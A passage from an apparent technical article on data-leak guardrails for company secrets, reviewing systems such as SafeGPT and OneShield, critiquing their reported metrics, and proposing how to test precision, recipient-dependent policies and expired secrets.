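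A company with hundreds of entries would also have to decide which ones to show the model. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) arrange policies in a tree. Their model first selects the policy that applies, then checks the text against it. The model has less to read this way, but if it takes the wrong branch, it checks the text against the wrong policy.

### Combining patterns, models and lookup

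No single method suits every field of the specification, and some guardrails combine several. *SafeGPT* first uses patterns to find card numbers, API keys and similar strings. A trained model then looks for the names of customers and internal projects, and a final stage compares the prompt with a network of facts drawn from company documents. Depending on the estimated risk, the software blocks the prompt, asks the user to confirm it, or replaces the sensitive words.

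*SafeGPT* reports 92% precision and 87% recall in its introduction, but these figures don't match its results on any of the three test sets. On the set closest to company secrets, the system had 40.5% precision and 68.2% recall, and flagged 78.6% of the safe prompts. These percentages imply that the set had 22 unsafe prompts and 28 safe ones. A program that flagged all 50 would have had higher precision, at 44%, and caught every unsafe prompt. Simple keyword blocking also caught all 22 unsafe prompts, and flagged half of the safe ones.

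The researchers say the false positives reflect a deliberate choice to favor protecting intellectual property. They also removed parts of the system and tested it on personal data. Removing the name recognizer or the company facts changed nothing, while removing the patterns cut recall from 70% to 15%. They say the two semantic parts helped mainly with company secrets, but report no figures for this. All the test data were artificial.

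IBM's system separates detection from the decision about what to do. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers for subjects such as health advice, extractors for 13 kinds of personal information, and a comparison tool that searches for passages from a company's own documents. A separate policy manager uses all the findings to allow, mask or block the text. A company can therefore change its response to a finding without retraining the detectors, and use different rules in Europe and California.

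The comparison tool is the part most relevant to trade secrets. It finds documents similar in meaning to the text, then compares the wording more closely. IBM has used it to keep clients' confidential material out of synthetic training data. It looks for exact or nearly exact reuse, so it may miss a thorough paraphrase. DeLuca and colleagues give accuracy figures for several other detectors but not for this one.

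Neither evaluation tested whether the system could let the offer go to Marlow but block the same words from going to a rival. They also didn't test whether the system would let a secret through once it had been published.

### A fair test

A company should begin with its own outgoing messages, sent after it finished the specification. Labelers need to see the recipients, approvals and publication dates. Messages written by a language model are a poor substitute because they may not resemble what employees write. For this reason, *Guarding Your Conversations* (Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2025) used real questions from health websites to test a program that removes personal details from prompts. The questions contained few such details, so the researchers had to add some by hand.

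The company will probably have to plant some leaks too. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a leak and the guardrail catches 90% of them. About one in 10,000 of the messages it doesn't flag would be a leak, so a reviewer could read thousands without finding any.

The planted messages should include pairs with the same text but different recipients, such as Marlow and its supplier's rival. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) offers a good way to score them. It tests image classifiers on the same image under two policies that require different answers, and counts the pair as correct only if both answers are right. A program that reads only an email's text scores zero on such pairs, even though it gets half of the individual messages right.

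Paraphrases need a similar control. "Marlow gets $8 off list" should raise an alarm when it goes to the rival, while "The courier charged us $84" should not. Otherwise a program could score well by blocking every message that contains a price.

To test how the guardrail handles expired secrets, the company can send the same message the day before publication and the day after. It should also repeat the test with a publication record that arrives a week late, since such delays are likely in practice.

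A guardrail's precision has to be measured on ordinary traffic, because test sets usually contain a much higher share of violations than real messages do. Half of AdaGuard's test examples were violations, and *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) used a balanced set of 59,997 examples. DeLuca and colleagues report that a detector for text about self-harm had 96% precision on their test data, but between 30% and 38% on real submissions to a public software project. Precision fell because such text was much rarer in the real submissions, even though the false positive rate was also lower there, at 0.3% or less compared with 2%.

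A company can measure precision by running the guardrail in log-only mode and investigating every alarm, or a random sample if there are too many. To check the limit on delayed offers, it can test the guardrail on 300 randomly chosen permitted messages that contain the price. If the guardrail would have held none of them, the company can be about 95% confident that it would hold fewer than 1% of such messages.

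### Secrets that aren't in the specification

A company can't write an entry for a secret that nobody has recognized. An engineer may mention in an email that a furnace works better at 840 degrees, months before anyone realizes that competitors would pay to know this. No entry covers the temperature and nobody has been named as its owner, so the guardrail has no basis for holding the email. The company could hold everything the furnace team sends out, but that would stop a lot of harmless mail. A classifier might help by flagging documents that resemble existing entries, so that somebody can decide whether to add them, but it is least likely to flag a discovery on a new subject.

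The specification is also a secret. A competitor who obtained it would learn what the supplier values most, who may receive each item, and when each one expires. Storing hashes instead of the prices gives little protection, because there are only about 100,000 prices up to $1,000 in whole cents, and an ordinary computer can hash them all almost immediately to find the match. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this unless the thief also gets the key.

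Checking a message can disclose it. Dobrovolskyi points out that companies which use an outside classification service must upload the documents they want to protect. A company can avoid this disclosure by running a model on its own computers, or by signing a contract that requires the service to keep the documents confidential, if it trusts the provider to honour it.

The guardrail's responses can also reveal confidential information. An employee who isn't supposed to know Marlow's price could draft messages to an outside address at $82, $83 and $84 and see which one the guardrail stops. A notice reading "This contains Marlow's confidential price" would confirm the guess. The guardrail could instead notify the sender only that the message needs approval, send the reason to the sales manager, and alert her to repeated attempts.
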